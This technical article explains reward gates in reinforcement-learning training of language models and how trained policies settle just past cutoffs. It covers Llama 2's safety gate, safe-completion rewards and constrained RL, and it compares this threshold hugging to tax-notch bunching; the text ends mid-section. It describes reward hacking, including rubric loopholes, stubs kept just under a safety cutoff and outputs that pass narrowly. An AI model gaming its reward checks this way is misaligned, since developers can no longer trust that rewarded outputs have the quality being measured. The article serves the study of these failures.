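# How reinforcement-learning policies behave at hard reward thresholds

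## What a reward gate is and how it is built

A reward gate is a rule in AI training that counts one reward only if a second score reaches a cutoff. If the second score falls short, the output earns either zero or that second score instead. Developers of language models use gates when one quality must take priority over another. For example, a helpful answer should earn nothing for its helpfulness if it is dangerous, and neat working should earn nothing if the final answer is wrong.

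A reward gate works like a filter, but the model adapts to it. Training moves the model toward higher reward, so its outputs tend to collect just past the gate's cutoff, a pattern known as threshold hugging.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it samples one reply from a probability distribution over possible replies. A scoring rule assigns that reply a number, the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with language models, the whole reply usually counts as one action with one reward.

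Some rewards come from simple checks, such as whether a final answer matches the known one. For qualities that no simple check can capture, developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. They train it on pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. They usually assume that a person prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability $\text{sigmoid}(r_a - r_b)$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the model's scores for the two replies and $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score is only an estimate of quality. When a policy learns to produce replies that score well without being good, researchers call this reward hacking.

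The standard way to turn scores into updates is the policy gradient, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ in essentially this form:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected reward, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the reply, and $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that reply more likely. The baseline $b(x)$ is typically the average reward for the prompt. Replies that score above the baseline become more likely, and replies that score below it become less likely. The formula uses the reward's value, not its slope, so it works even when the reward jumps, as it does at a gate.

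Most setups that rely on a reward model also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the policy matches its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A reward model is most reliable on replies like those it was trained on, so the penalty helps keep the policy's replies close to them. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common now that much training uses checkable answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it makes reward hacking more likely when the score comes from a reward model or from a language model acting as judge.

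Many recent experiments with gates use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and grades each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of one reply, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ replaces $R - b$ in the policy gradient. Four replies with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling all four rewards would leave these advantages unchanged. So under GRPO, the absolute size of a gate's jump matters less than its size relative to the other reward differences within the group.

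### Three forms of gate

A gate needs a gating model, which may be a reward model, a classifier or a simple check. The gating model gives each output a gating score $s$, where higher is better. The gate opens when the score reaches the cutoff $\tau$, and the output then receives the gated reward $h$. An output's margin is the distance between its gating score and the cutoff.

An override gate pays the gating score itself while that score is too low, and switches to the gated reward once it is high enough:

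$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s < \tau \\ h & \text{if } s \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

A veto pays nothing below the cutoff:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s < \tau \\ h & \text{if } s \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

Multiplication has no fixed cutoff and scales one score by the other:

$$r = s \cdot h$$

Override and veto are hard gates, because the total reward jumps at a single point. Multiplication is a soft gate when $s$ can take values between 0 and 1, since it opens gradually. If $s$ can only be 0 or 1, multiplying by it is the same thing as a veto. What an output gains by crossing the cutoff, with its gated reward unchanged, differs from form to form:

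| Form | Reward just below $\tau$ | Reward at $\tau$ | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | about $\tau$ | $h$ | $h - \tau$ |
| Veto | 0 | $h$ | $h$ |
| Multiplication | about $\tau h$ | $\tau h$ | none |

Vetoes are common in current work on reasoning and on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet. The simplest veto tests whether the answer is right. In *H²R* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a right one gets between 0.6 and 1, depending on how well the reasoning scores. *StructReward* (2026) multiplies the reward for good intermediate steps by the correctness of the final answer. Its small reward for correct formatting is outside the gate, so a wrong answer can still receive it.

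*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds vetoes during training. At each step, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring reply with a strong reference answer. If the judge finds that the reply exploited a loophole in the rubric, it either rewrites the criterion or adds a new one forbidding the exploit. The ordinary reward is the share of criteria the reply meets, and violating any of the added criteria multiplies it by zero. The paper says this makes hacking "categorically unprofitable", but that holds only for violations the judge notices.

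*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate instead of simply giving essential criteria large weights, because a weighted sum lets gains on minor criteria make up for failure on an essential one. The gate sets the reward for content to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but below 1.

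These designs differ in whether an output can pass narrowly. A check that only marks outputs right or wrong has no margin to measure. With a graded score and a cutoff of 0.5, a policy can learn to score 0.51 as easily as 0.95.

A veto also requires that the gated reward never be negative. Reward-model scores are often negative, since training doesn't prevent it. If $h = -2$, failing the gate would earn 0 and passing it would earn −2, so the policy would learn to fail. Rubric scores avoid this problem because they run from 0 to 1.

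### Llama 2's override gate

A well-documented override gate comes from Meta's Llama 2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model struggles to judge both. Each started as a copy of the chat model, with the part that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single score. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model picked the reply annotators preferred in 64.5% of all pairs, and in 94.3% of pairs where annotators had called one reply significantly better.

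Meta combined the two scores, $R_s$ for safety and $R_h$ for helpfulness, by a piecewise rule:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe reply. On those prompts the reward is the safety score alone, so there is no gate and a safer reply always gets a higher reward. The gate applies to all other prompts. If a reply's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is that score. If it is 0.15 or higher, the reward is the helpfulness score, and making the reply safer doesn't increase it.

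Touvron and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.15 to filter out unsafe replies and report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on the safety test set. If "unsafe" is the class being detected, which is the natural reading, 89% of the replies below the cutoff were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe replies fell below it. The other 45% of the unsafe replies were false acceptances, which are outputs that pass the gate without the quality it is meant to check.

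Both figures were measured on a fixed test set, so they are weak evidence of how the gate performs on a policy that has trained against the cutoff for hundreds of updates. The safety data also leaned towards adversarial prompts, whereas the gate applies to prompts without a safety tag. Unsafe replies are presumably rarer on those prompts, and a detector's precision tends to fall as its target becomes rarer. The low cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more unsafe replies. The choice of cutoff also affects which weaknesses a policy ends up exploiting.

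Before training on the combined score, Meta transformed it twice. The logit function, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, reverses the sigmoid and spreads out scores near 0 and 1. Whitening then shifts and rescales the results to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Meta says it did this for stability and to balance the score properly against the KL penalty. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. Both transformations keep scores in the same order, so neither can remove the jump at 0.15 or reverse its direction.

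### When crossing the cutoff lowers the reward

That direction can also be downward. For example, two invented replies to an untagged prompt under the Llama 2 rule both have a safety score of 0.14. One is a thorough answer with a helpfulness score of 0.80, and the other is a stub that barely answers the question and has a helpfulness score of 0.05. A small change of wording then raises each safety score to 0.16 without changing helpfulness.

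| | Reward at $s = 0.14$ | Reward at $s = 0.16$ | Change | Change after the logit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer ($h = 0.80$) | 0.14 | 0.80 | +0.66 | +3.20 |
| Stub ($h = 0.05$) | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.09 | −1.13 |

The thorough answer gains a lot of reward by becoming slightly safer, while the stub loses reward. The highest-reward stub is one that looks just unsafe enough to stay under the cutoff. The logit step makes this worse by reducing the thorough answer's gain from about seven times the stub's loss to less than three times. Whitening doesn't change that ratio.

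With a cutoff of 0.15, the trap catches only very unhelpful replies, which a policy that has already learned to chat will rarely produce. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would catch every reply with a helpfulness score below 0.5. The underlying problem is that an override gate compares two scores that are not on a common scale. Training on pairs teaches a reward model how far apart two replies should score, but adding the same constant to every score would leave the training loss unchanged, so a score of 0.15 for helpfulness need not be equivalent to 0.15 for safety.

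Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Safe RLHF* that ordinary preference models capture safety thresholds poorly. They therefore trained their model of harm with an extra loss term that pushes scores above zero for replies people labelled harmful and below zero for replies they labelled harmless, so that zero serves as the cutoff.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5, multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score to get the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) introduced this method to replace an approach in which the model decided from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. For each safety-related prompt and sampled reply, separate reward models score safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1. A reply with no violation gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation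 gets 0, and borderline, low-severity violations fall in between.

Helpfulness can be direct, when the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives the policy a reason to be indirectly helpful when a direct answer would be unsafe. If a user requests technical details that could serve either a professional or an attacker, a complete answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, giving a reward of 0.27. A high-level answer with scores of 0.6 and 1.0 would receive 0.60, and a bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1.0 would receive only 0.10.

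When the reward is the product of the safety score $s$ and the helpfulness score $h$, a small rise in $s$ increases it by $h$ times that rise, and a small rise in $h$ increases it by $s$ times that rise. Raising the safety score therefore keeps increasing the reward up to a score of 1, whereas in Llama 2 it stops doing so at 0.15. But a nearly useless reply gains little from becoming safer, and a reply with a safety score of 0 gains nothing from becoming more helpful. If the safety model scores almost every reply 0 or 1, the product behaves in practice like a veto rather than a gradual gate.

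Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and four replies to each. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous, dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The whole safety-training method differed between the models, including the example answers they imitated before reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate how much of the gain came from the multiplication.

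### A gate on each output and a limit on the average

Another approach treats safety as a constraint, maximising helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. Dai and colleagues first require every reply to every prompt to have a harm score of zero or less. Guaranteeing this for all possible replies is hard with reinforcement learning, so they relax the requirement and limit only the average harm score. They enforce this limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on harm, and training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting $\lambda$. For a given $\lambda$, each reply is worth its reward minus $\lambda$ times its harm score, which is a linear function with no jumps.

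A constraint on average cost lets a very safe reply offset an unsafe one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two prompts. The reply to the first has a cost of −10, which is very safe, and the reply to the second has a cost of 5, which is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the constraint. A gate on each output would pass the first reply and fail the second.

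The effect also appeared in training. Peng and colleagues took a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint made it no safer, but penalising the excess cost of each unsafe reply reduced the number of unsafe replies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) still deliberately constrains the average, arguing that a constraint on every reply would make training focus on the worst violation and become brittle.

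A gate falls between the two kinds of constraint. It applies to each output separately, but it penalizes failure rather than forbidding it. Under a veto, a policy's expected reward is its pass rate (the share of its outputs that reach the cutoff) times the average gated reward of the outputs that pass. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average of 0.80 earns 0.72, while one that always passes with an average of 0.70 earns 0.70, so training favors the policy that fails one time in ten. A veto does prevent the trade in Peng and colleagues' example, because an output far above the cutoff earns no more than one that just passes with the same gated reward, and so has no extra credit to offset a failure elsewhere.

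## Why trained policies settle just past the cutoff

A veto gives no extra reward for clearing the cutoff by a wider margin. If a higher gating score lowers the rest of the reward, a policy therefore gets more reward by letting that score drop to just above the cutoff. Even without this tradeoff, a policy whose outputs mostly fail at first tends to end up near the cutoff, because most of the few that pass are already close to it.

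### When a higher score costs something

This example shows how a penalty on higher scores determines how far past the cutoff a policy settles. Suppose a policy's gating scores are roughly normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, and the cutoff $\tau$ is 0.5. A passing output earns a reward of $B = 1$, and a failing one earns nothing. Each unit of gating score also reduces the reward by $c = 0.1$, because a higher score sacrifices something else that training rewards. For instance, a safer reply may be less specific. For now, training can change $\mu$ but not $\sigma$.

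The expected reward is the pass rate times $B$, minus the cost:

$$J(\mu) = B\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{\sigma}\right) - c\,\mu$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so the first term contains the pass rate. Raising $\mu$ a little carries some outputs over the cutoff, and the number it carries over depends on how densely the outputs lie there. The best $\mu$ is the point where this gain equals the cost:

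$$\frac{B}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(\mu-\tau)^2/2\sigma^2} = c$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mu = \tau + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{B}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

With the numbers above, the fraction inside the logarithm is 39.9 and the square root is 2.72. The best mean score is therefore 0.77, a margin of 0.27.

| Mean score $\mu$ | Pass rate | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
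| 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 0.60 | 84.1% | 0.060 | 0.781 |
| 0.70 | 97.7% | 0.070 | 0.907 |
| 0.77 | 99.7% | 0.077 | 0.920 |
| 0.90 | over 99.9% | 0.090 | 0.910 |

The policy keeps a margin as large as 0.27 only because its scores vary. With a mean exactly at the cutoff of 0.5, half its outputs would fail. If the spread falls to 0.01, the same formula gives a margin of 0.035, with a pass rate of 99.97%. As the spread approaches zero, so does the margin, because a more deterministic policy needs less room to keep its outputs above the cutoff.

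Training can also raise the expected reward by reducing the spread. With the best mean for each spread, the expected reward is 0.920 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.946 at $\sigma = 0.01$. Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards often makes language models' outputs less varied, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this pattern to the structure of those rewards. A comfortable margin early in training is therefore weak evidence that the margin will still be comfortable at the end.

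The reward and the cost affect the margin much less than the spread does, because the margin depends on them through a logarithm. Doubling $B$ widens the margin only from 0.27 to 0.30. Raising the cost tenfold narrows it from 0.27 to 0.17 and lowers the pass rate to 95%. If the cost rises above about 1.4 per unit, though, the policy gets a higher net return by letting its score fall to zero than by aiming to pass the gate.

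The equation has another solution at a mean score of 0.23, which is 0.27 below the cutoff, and the expected reward is at a minimum there. Below that score, a policy gains more by reducing the cost term in its reward than by slightly raising its tiny chance of passing, so the weak gradient moves the policy away from the cutoff.

### When a higher score costs nothing

If $c = 0$ and training has no KL penalty, the reward is nearly the same at every safe distance from the cutoff. Dymetman describes the extreme case of a pass/fail reward, where every policy that always passes earns the maximum, whether it repeats one passing output or produces all of them.

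A KL penalty breaks the tie. For any reward $R$, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

A veto with a constant gated reward $B$ multiplies only the probabilities of passing outputs, all by the same factor $e^{B/\beta}$, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. Passing outputs become more common, but their proportions relative to one another stay the same as in the starting model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the starting model with its failing outputs removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

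Suppose the starting model in the running example has a mean gating score of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1. The cutoff of 0.5 is then two standard deviations up, and only 2.3% of outputs pass. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each passing output becomes about 22,000 times likelier relative to each failing one, and the pass rate rises to 99.8%. The passing outputs still have the shape of a normal curve's upper tail, which falls steeply. Their average distance above the cutoff, in standard deviations, is

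$$\frac{\phi(2)}{1-\Phi(2)} - 2 = \frac{0.0540}{0.0228} - 2 \approx 0.37$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The average passing output therefore scores 0.537, and half of them clear the cutoff by less than 0.03.

The penalty's weight determines how many outputs pass, but not where the passing ones lie. At $\beta = 0.5$, only 15% of outputs pass, and those still clear the cutoff by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. This average margin shrinks as the cutoff rises, from 0.53 standard deviations when the cutoff is one standard deviation up to 0.28 when it is three. Subtracting the earlier 0.1 per unit of score from the reward, at $\beta = 0.1$, reduces the average margin by only about 0.001. In this setting, the starting distribution accounts for nearly all of the clustering just past the cutoff.

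The mechanism works only if the starting model passes sometimes but not always. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if none of the starting model's outputs pass, or if all of them do, the best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model. Training makes passing outputs more likely and failing ones less likely, so it needs some of each. It can't introduce passing outputs that the starting model could never produce, because the KL penalty on them is infinite.

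The calculation with a cost gives an average score of 0.77, and the one with a KL penalty gives 0.54, because they assume different kinds of policy. The first assumes that scores follow a bell curve of fixed width, so training can keep the lower tail out of the failing region only by moving the whole curve up. The second assumes that training can remove exactly the part of the curve below the cutoff, which would require the policy to tell a reply that scores 0.49 from one that scores 0.51 before writing it. Real networks can do this only roughly, so their margins should usually be wider than the KL calculation suggests.

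Dymetman argues that this limitation can also make the policy a poor match for the filtered model. In one example, three of five possible outputs pass, and the starting model produces those three 10%, 22% and 18% of the time. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the three passing outputs in their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective, even though it is much less like the filtered model. When a policy collapses onto a few outputs like this, the KL calculation no longer determines its margin, and the favoured outputs might lie anywhere above the cutoff.

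### The boundary theorem

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for constrained reinforcement learning in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They study a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, each action brings a reward and a cost, and later rewards and costs count for less. The best policy maximises total expected reward while keeping total expected cost at or below a limit $d$. They show that, under certain conditions, this policy's total expected cost is exactly $d$.

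The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a free choice among all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also assumes that at least one policy meets the limit and that every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it. Under these assumptions, every optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$.

The proof mixes two policies. Suppose, for contradiction, that an optimal policy has an expected cost below $d$. Some second policy earns more reward but has an expected cost above $d$. The two can be blended by averaging how often each one takes each action in each state, and some single policy always reproduces that average. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, so a small enough share of the second policy raises the reward while keeping the cost within the limit. This contradicts the assumption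 that the first policy was optimal.

For example, suppose the careful policy has a reward of 5 and a cost of 10, the reckless policy has a reward of 11 and a cost of 40, and the cost limit is 25. An equal mix of the two has an average reward of 8 and an average cost of exactly 25.

A neural network may be unable to represent the blend. Fan and colleagues extend the theorem only to networks that can reach the true constrained optimum. They also show that a policy with unused allowance can gain reward by using some of it if the gradients of reward and cost point partly in the same direction.

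Their algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), aims for the limit directly. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, and let $\delta$ be the expected cost minus $d$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update direction is

$$\left(g_r - \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c\right) - \eta\,\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}$$

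The bracketed part is the reward gradient with its cost-changing component removed, so a small step along it raises reward while leaving cost about the same. The remaining term lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under, with a strength set by $\eta$. The combined step is equivalent to using a Lagrange multiplier computed from the current gradients and $\delta$.

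Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the expected cost converges to the limit $d$ from either side. The proof does not cover the practical version of BSPG, which estimates gradients from samples. The result also holds when the best policy already has an expected cost below $d$. In that case BSPG raises the cost to $d$ and loses reward, so it suits only problems where the limit reduces the achievable reward.

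Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a simulated navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. They report the results only as training curves, without numerical values. BSPG earned the most reward and kept its cost close to the limit, while two other methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well below it. This supports the theorem that leaving part of the cost allowance unused lowers reward, at least on this one task. The results also show that ordinary constrained training does not always reach the boundary, where the theorem places the best policy.

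### Why an average at the limit does not mean hugging

A policy's average cost can equal the limit even if no single output comes near it. If a language model's whole reply counts as its only action, the equal blend above might produce replies that cost either 10 or 40. The average is 25, but every reply is 15 above or below it. Peng and colleagues' two-prompt example has the same structure.

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a car that can take either of two routes to a goal. One route has a lower average cost but a longer tail of high-cost trips, so its cost exceeds 10 more often. A constraint on the average cost favours that route, even if a cost above 10 means a catastrophe. Jung and colleagues instead limit the probability that the total cost exceeds the threshold.

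The theorem comes closer to describing a gate if a failed output costs 1 and a passing output costs 0. The average cost is then the failure rate, which a developer might limit to 5%. If the policy could earn more by failing more often, and the theorem's other conditions hold, the best policy fails exactly 5% of the time. Policies can therefore use up a failure allowance as well as a margin. But the result doesn't determine whether the passing outputs score 0.51 or 0.95, which is the question in threshold hugging.

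### Measured scores near a cutoff

Few studies publish the gating scores of a trained policy, and even fewer do so for language models trained against a hard gate. One of the clearest measurements comes from nuclear fusion. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller adjusts the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. Higher pressure produces more fusion power but tends to cause a tearing instability, which can end the run.

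The reward was an override gate. Its gating score $T$ was a neural network's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the likelihood of an instability 25 milliseconds ahead, so lower was better. If $T$ was below a cutoff $k$, the reward was the plasma's normalised pressure. Otherwise it was $k - T$. Two comparison runs without the controller had target pressures of 1.7 and 2.3, so getting $T$ below $k$ was worth roughly two points. Because $k - T$ is never positive when $T$ is at or above $k$, crossing the cutoff did not lower the reward.

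With the cutoff $k$ set to 0.5, the estimated likelihood of instability stayed just below 0.5 until the end of the run. With $k = 0.7$, the controller raised the pressure more aggressively early on, and the likelihood settled at around 0.7. The likelihood moved with the cutoff, as the theory predicts. With $k = 0.2$, the controller kept the likelihood under 0.2 for about five seconds, but an instability then ended the run. The controller had tried to reduce the beam power further, but the power was already at a preset minimum that training had not taken into account.

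Seo and colleagues also looked at the controller's predicted effect on 1,000 plasma states from past experiments. It reduced the likelihood of an instability in 98.6% of the states with $T$ above 0.5 and increased the pressure in 90.7% of those with $T$ below 0.5. These opposing pushes hold a policy at a cutoff. The controller was deterministic, with noise added only during training, so the formula from the running example would predict a small margin.

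The experiment has two main weaknesses. Seo and colleagues report only one run for each cutoff under comparable conditions, and their likelihoods come from a prediction model that is sensitive to measurement error. An error of 10% in electron density changes the estimated likelihood by about 20%, so a plasma that appears just inside the cutoff could be outside it.

*Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) reports averages and spreads for several cutoffs in drug design. Wu, Cashman and colleagues trained models to modify a molecule so that it binds better to a viral protein while staying similar to the original, and compared their own method, DGAPN, with an earlier one, MolDQN. The reward had a kink at the similarity cutoff instead of a jump. It fell by one point for each 0.01 of similarity below the cutoff, and similarity above the cutoff added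 nothing.

| Cutoff | MolDQN similarity | MolDQN improvement | DGAPN similarity | DGAPN improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.26 ± 0.18 | 1.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.32 ± 0.21 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.42 ± 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 ± 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 0.33 |

A cutoff of 0 has no effect, so the first row shows how each method behaves without a constraint. A cutoff of 0.2 raises the averages only slightly, since both were already a little above it. At 0.4 and 0.6, the averages rise to between 0.02 and 0.07 above the cutoff, and the molecules improve less. Comparing these averages with the first row gives stronger evidence of the cutoff's effect than a single average near a threshold would. Economists need the same kind of comparison to measure bunching around tax thresholds.

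A policy can average just past a cutoff even when many of its outputs miss it. At a cutoff of 0.4, DGAPN's similarity scores averaged 0.42 with a spread of 0.18. Because similarity can't exceed 1, a spread that large means some molecules fell below the cutoff. MolDQN's scores varied less, although their spread also grew as the cutoff rose.

The original MolDQN paper, *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), helps explain why the averages follow the cutoff. It used a different target property but the same penalty of 100 points per unit of missing similarity. All the molecules produced by the stronger version of MolDQN met the cutoff. The average improvement fell from 7.04 with no effective cutoff to 5.06, 3.37 and 1.86 at cutoffs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a loss of roughly 8 to 10 points per unit of similarity. This loss was far smaller than the penalty for missing the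 cutoff, but similarity beyond the cutoff brought no reward to offset it, so the total reward was highest at the cutoff itself. By the end of training, MolDQN took a random action only 1% of the time, so it needed little margin above the cutoff.

Evidence from language models is weaker. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) trained a model to reason within a budget of 87 tokens (words or pieces of words). One version of the length reward stayed at its maximum up to 87 tokens, then fell steadily to zero at 174. Outputs averaged 94 tokens, a length that loses only 8% of that reward. Another version rose to a peak at 87 tokens, then fell in the same way. With that version, outputs averaged 135 tokens. Since the two rewards were identical above 87 tokens, the threshold alone can't explain either average. Neither average shows how closely individual outputs clustered around the budget.

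### When hugging should not occur

Hugging depends on a trade-off, so it should disappear when the gating score and the gated reward rise together. In the running example, the cost is then negative, and the expected reward always increases with $\mu$. Careful working in a mathematics problem, for instance, might make a solution both clearer and more likely to be correct. Seo and colleagues found some plasma states in which raising the beam power lowered the likelihood of an instability. In such a state, a controller can increase the pressure and move away from the cutoff at the same time.

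A strong KL penalty can keep a policy just past the cutoff even when the gated reward rises with the gating score. Suppose the starting model has a mean score of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1, and the gated reward rises by one point for each unit of gating score. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average passing output clears the cutoff by 0.053, compared with 0.037 when the gated reward is constant. At $\beta = 0.02$, the average score is about 0.80, and the policy no longer settles just past the cutoff. The rising reward raises scores in both cases, but the larger $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, which rarely produces high scores.

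Hugging should also be absent when nearly all of a policy's outputs already pass by a wide margin, because the cutoff then gives the policy no reason to move. If the gating model is noisy and scores the same reply differently each time, even a deterministic policy can fail by chance, so it needs a margin proportional to the noise. Removing that noise would make the gate more accurate, but it would also let the policy move closer to the cutoff.

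Under an override gate, some outputs may gather on the failing side instead. *MolMem* (2026), which trains a language model to edit molecules, uses such a gate. An edit that falls short of the similarity cutoff loses two points per unit of shortfall. An edit that passes earns five times any improvement in the target property, or loses the amount by which the property worsens. An edit that worsens the property by 0.3 therefore scores −0.3 if it just passes and almost zero if it just fails. Until the model learns to find improvements, the highest-scoring of its bad edits are those that narrowly miss the cutoff.

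## Measuring threshold hugging with the economics of tax notches

An average score close to a cutoff doesn't show how many outputs the cutoff moved there, because some would have landed there anyway. Economists face the same problem when incomes cluster around a tax threshold. They estimate how incomes would be distributed without the threshold and count the excess near it, which they call bunching. Developers can make the same count with a policy's gating scores, and they can measure the distribution without the gate instead of estimating it, because they can run the policy without the gate.

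### Notches and kinks

A kink is a threshold where the slope of a payoff changes, and a notch is one where its level jumps, as Kleven (2016) explains in *Bunching*. Most income taxes have kinks, because a higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. Earning more therefore always increases take-home pay. Pakistan's income tax in the late 2000s had notches, because the rate for each bracket applied to a person's whole income. A self-employed person whose income rose from 500,000 to 500,001 rupees owed another 12,500 rupees in tax.

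A hard gate is a notch in the reward, while the similarity penalty in the drug-design experiments created a kink. A gate usually penalizes the opposite side of the threshold from a tax notch. Taxpayers bunch just below a tax threshold because going over it costs them money, while a policy's outputs bunch just above a gate's cutoff because falling short usually reduces the reward.

### The marginal buncher and the hole

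Suppose people who earn up to 500,000 rupees pay 10% of their entire income in tax, and people who earn more pay 12.5% of their entire income. Someone earning 500,000 keeps 450,000. Someone earning 505,000 keeps about 441,900, and take-home pay doesn't return to 450,000 until income reaches about 514,300. Economists call the range between 500,000 and 514,300 strictly dominated, because anyone in it could work less and keep more. If people understood the tax and could adjust their incomes freely, this range would be empty, however they weighed income against leisure.

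The notch also attracts people from beyond the dominated region. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, describe a person's choice of income $z$ with the utility function

$$u = z - T(z) - \frac{n}{1+1/e}\left(\frac{z}{n}\right)^{1+1/e}$$

Here $T(z)$ is the tax, $n$ is the person's earning ability, and the last term is the effort of earning $z$. The elasticity $e$ measures how strongly people respond to tax. If a person keeps 1% more of each extra rupee, income rises by about $e$ percent.

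The marginal buncher is the person who is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and earning the best possible income above it. With the invented tax and an elasticity of 0.1, this person would have earned about 546,000 rupees without the notch. Everyone who would have earned between 500,000 and 546,000 now earns 500,000. The marginal buncher's best income above the threshold is about 544,000, so the distribution has a hole from 500,000 to 544,000.

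A kink with the same two rates would cause much less bunching. If the 12.5% rate applied only to income above 500,000, only people who would have earned up to about 501,400 would bunch. With an elasticity of zero, nobody would bunch at the kink, but people would still move out of the dominated region created by the notch. People can therefore bunch heavily at a notch even if they barely respond to ordinary tax rates.

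### What Pakistani tax records show

Kleven and Waseem applied this model to every tax return filed in Pakistan, about a million a year. Waseem's *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013) presents a later version of their joint work, with about four million returns from 2006 to 2009.

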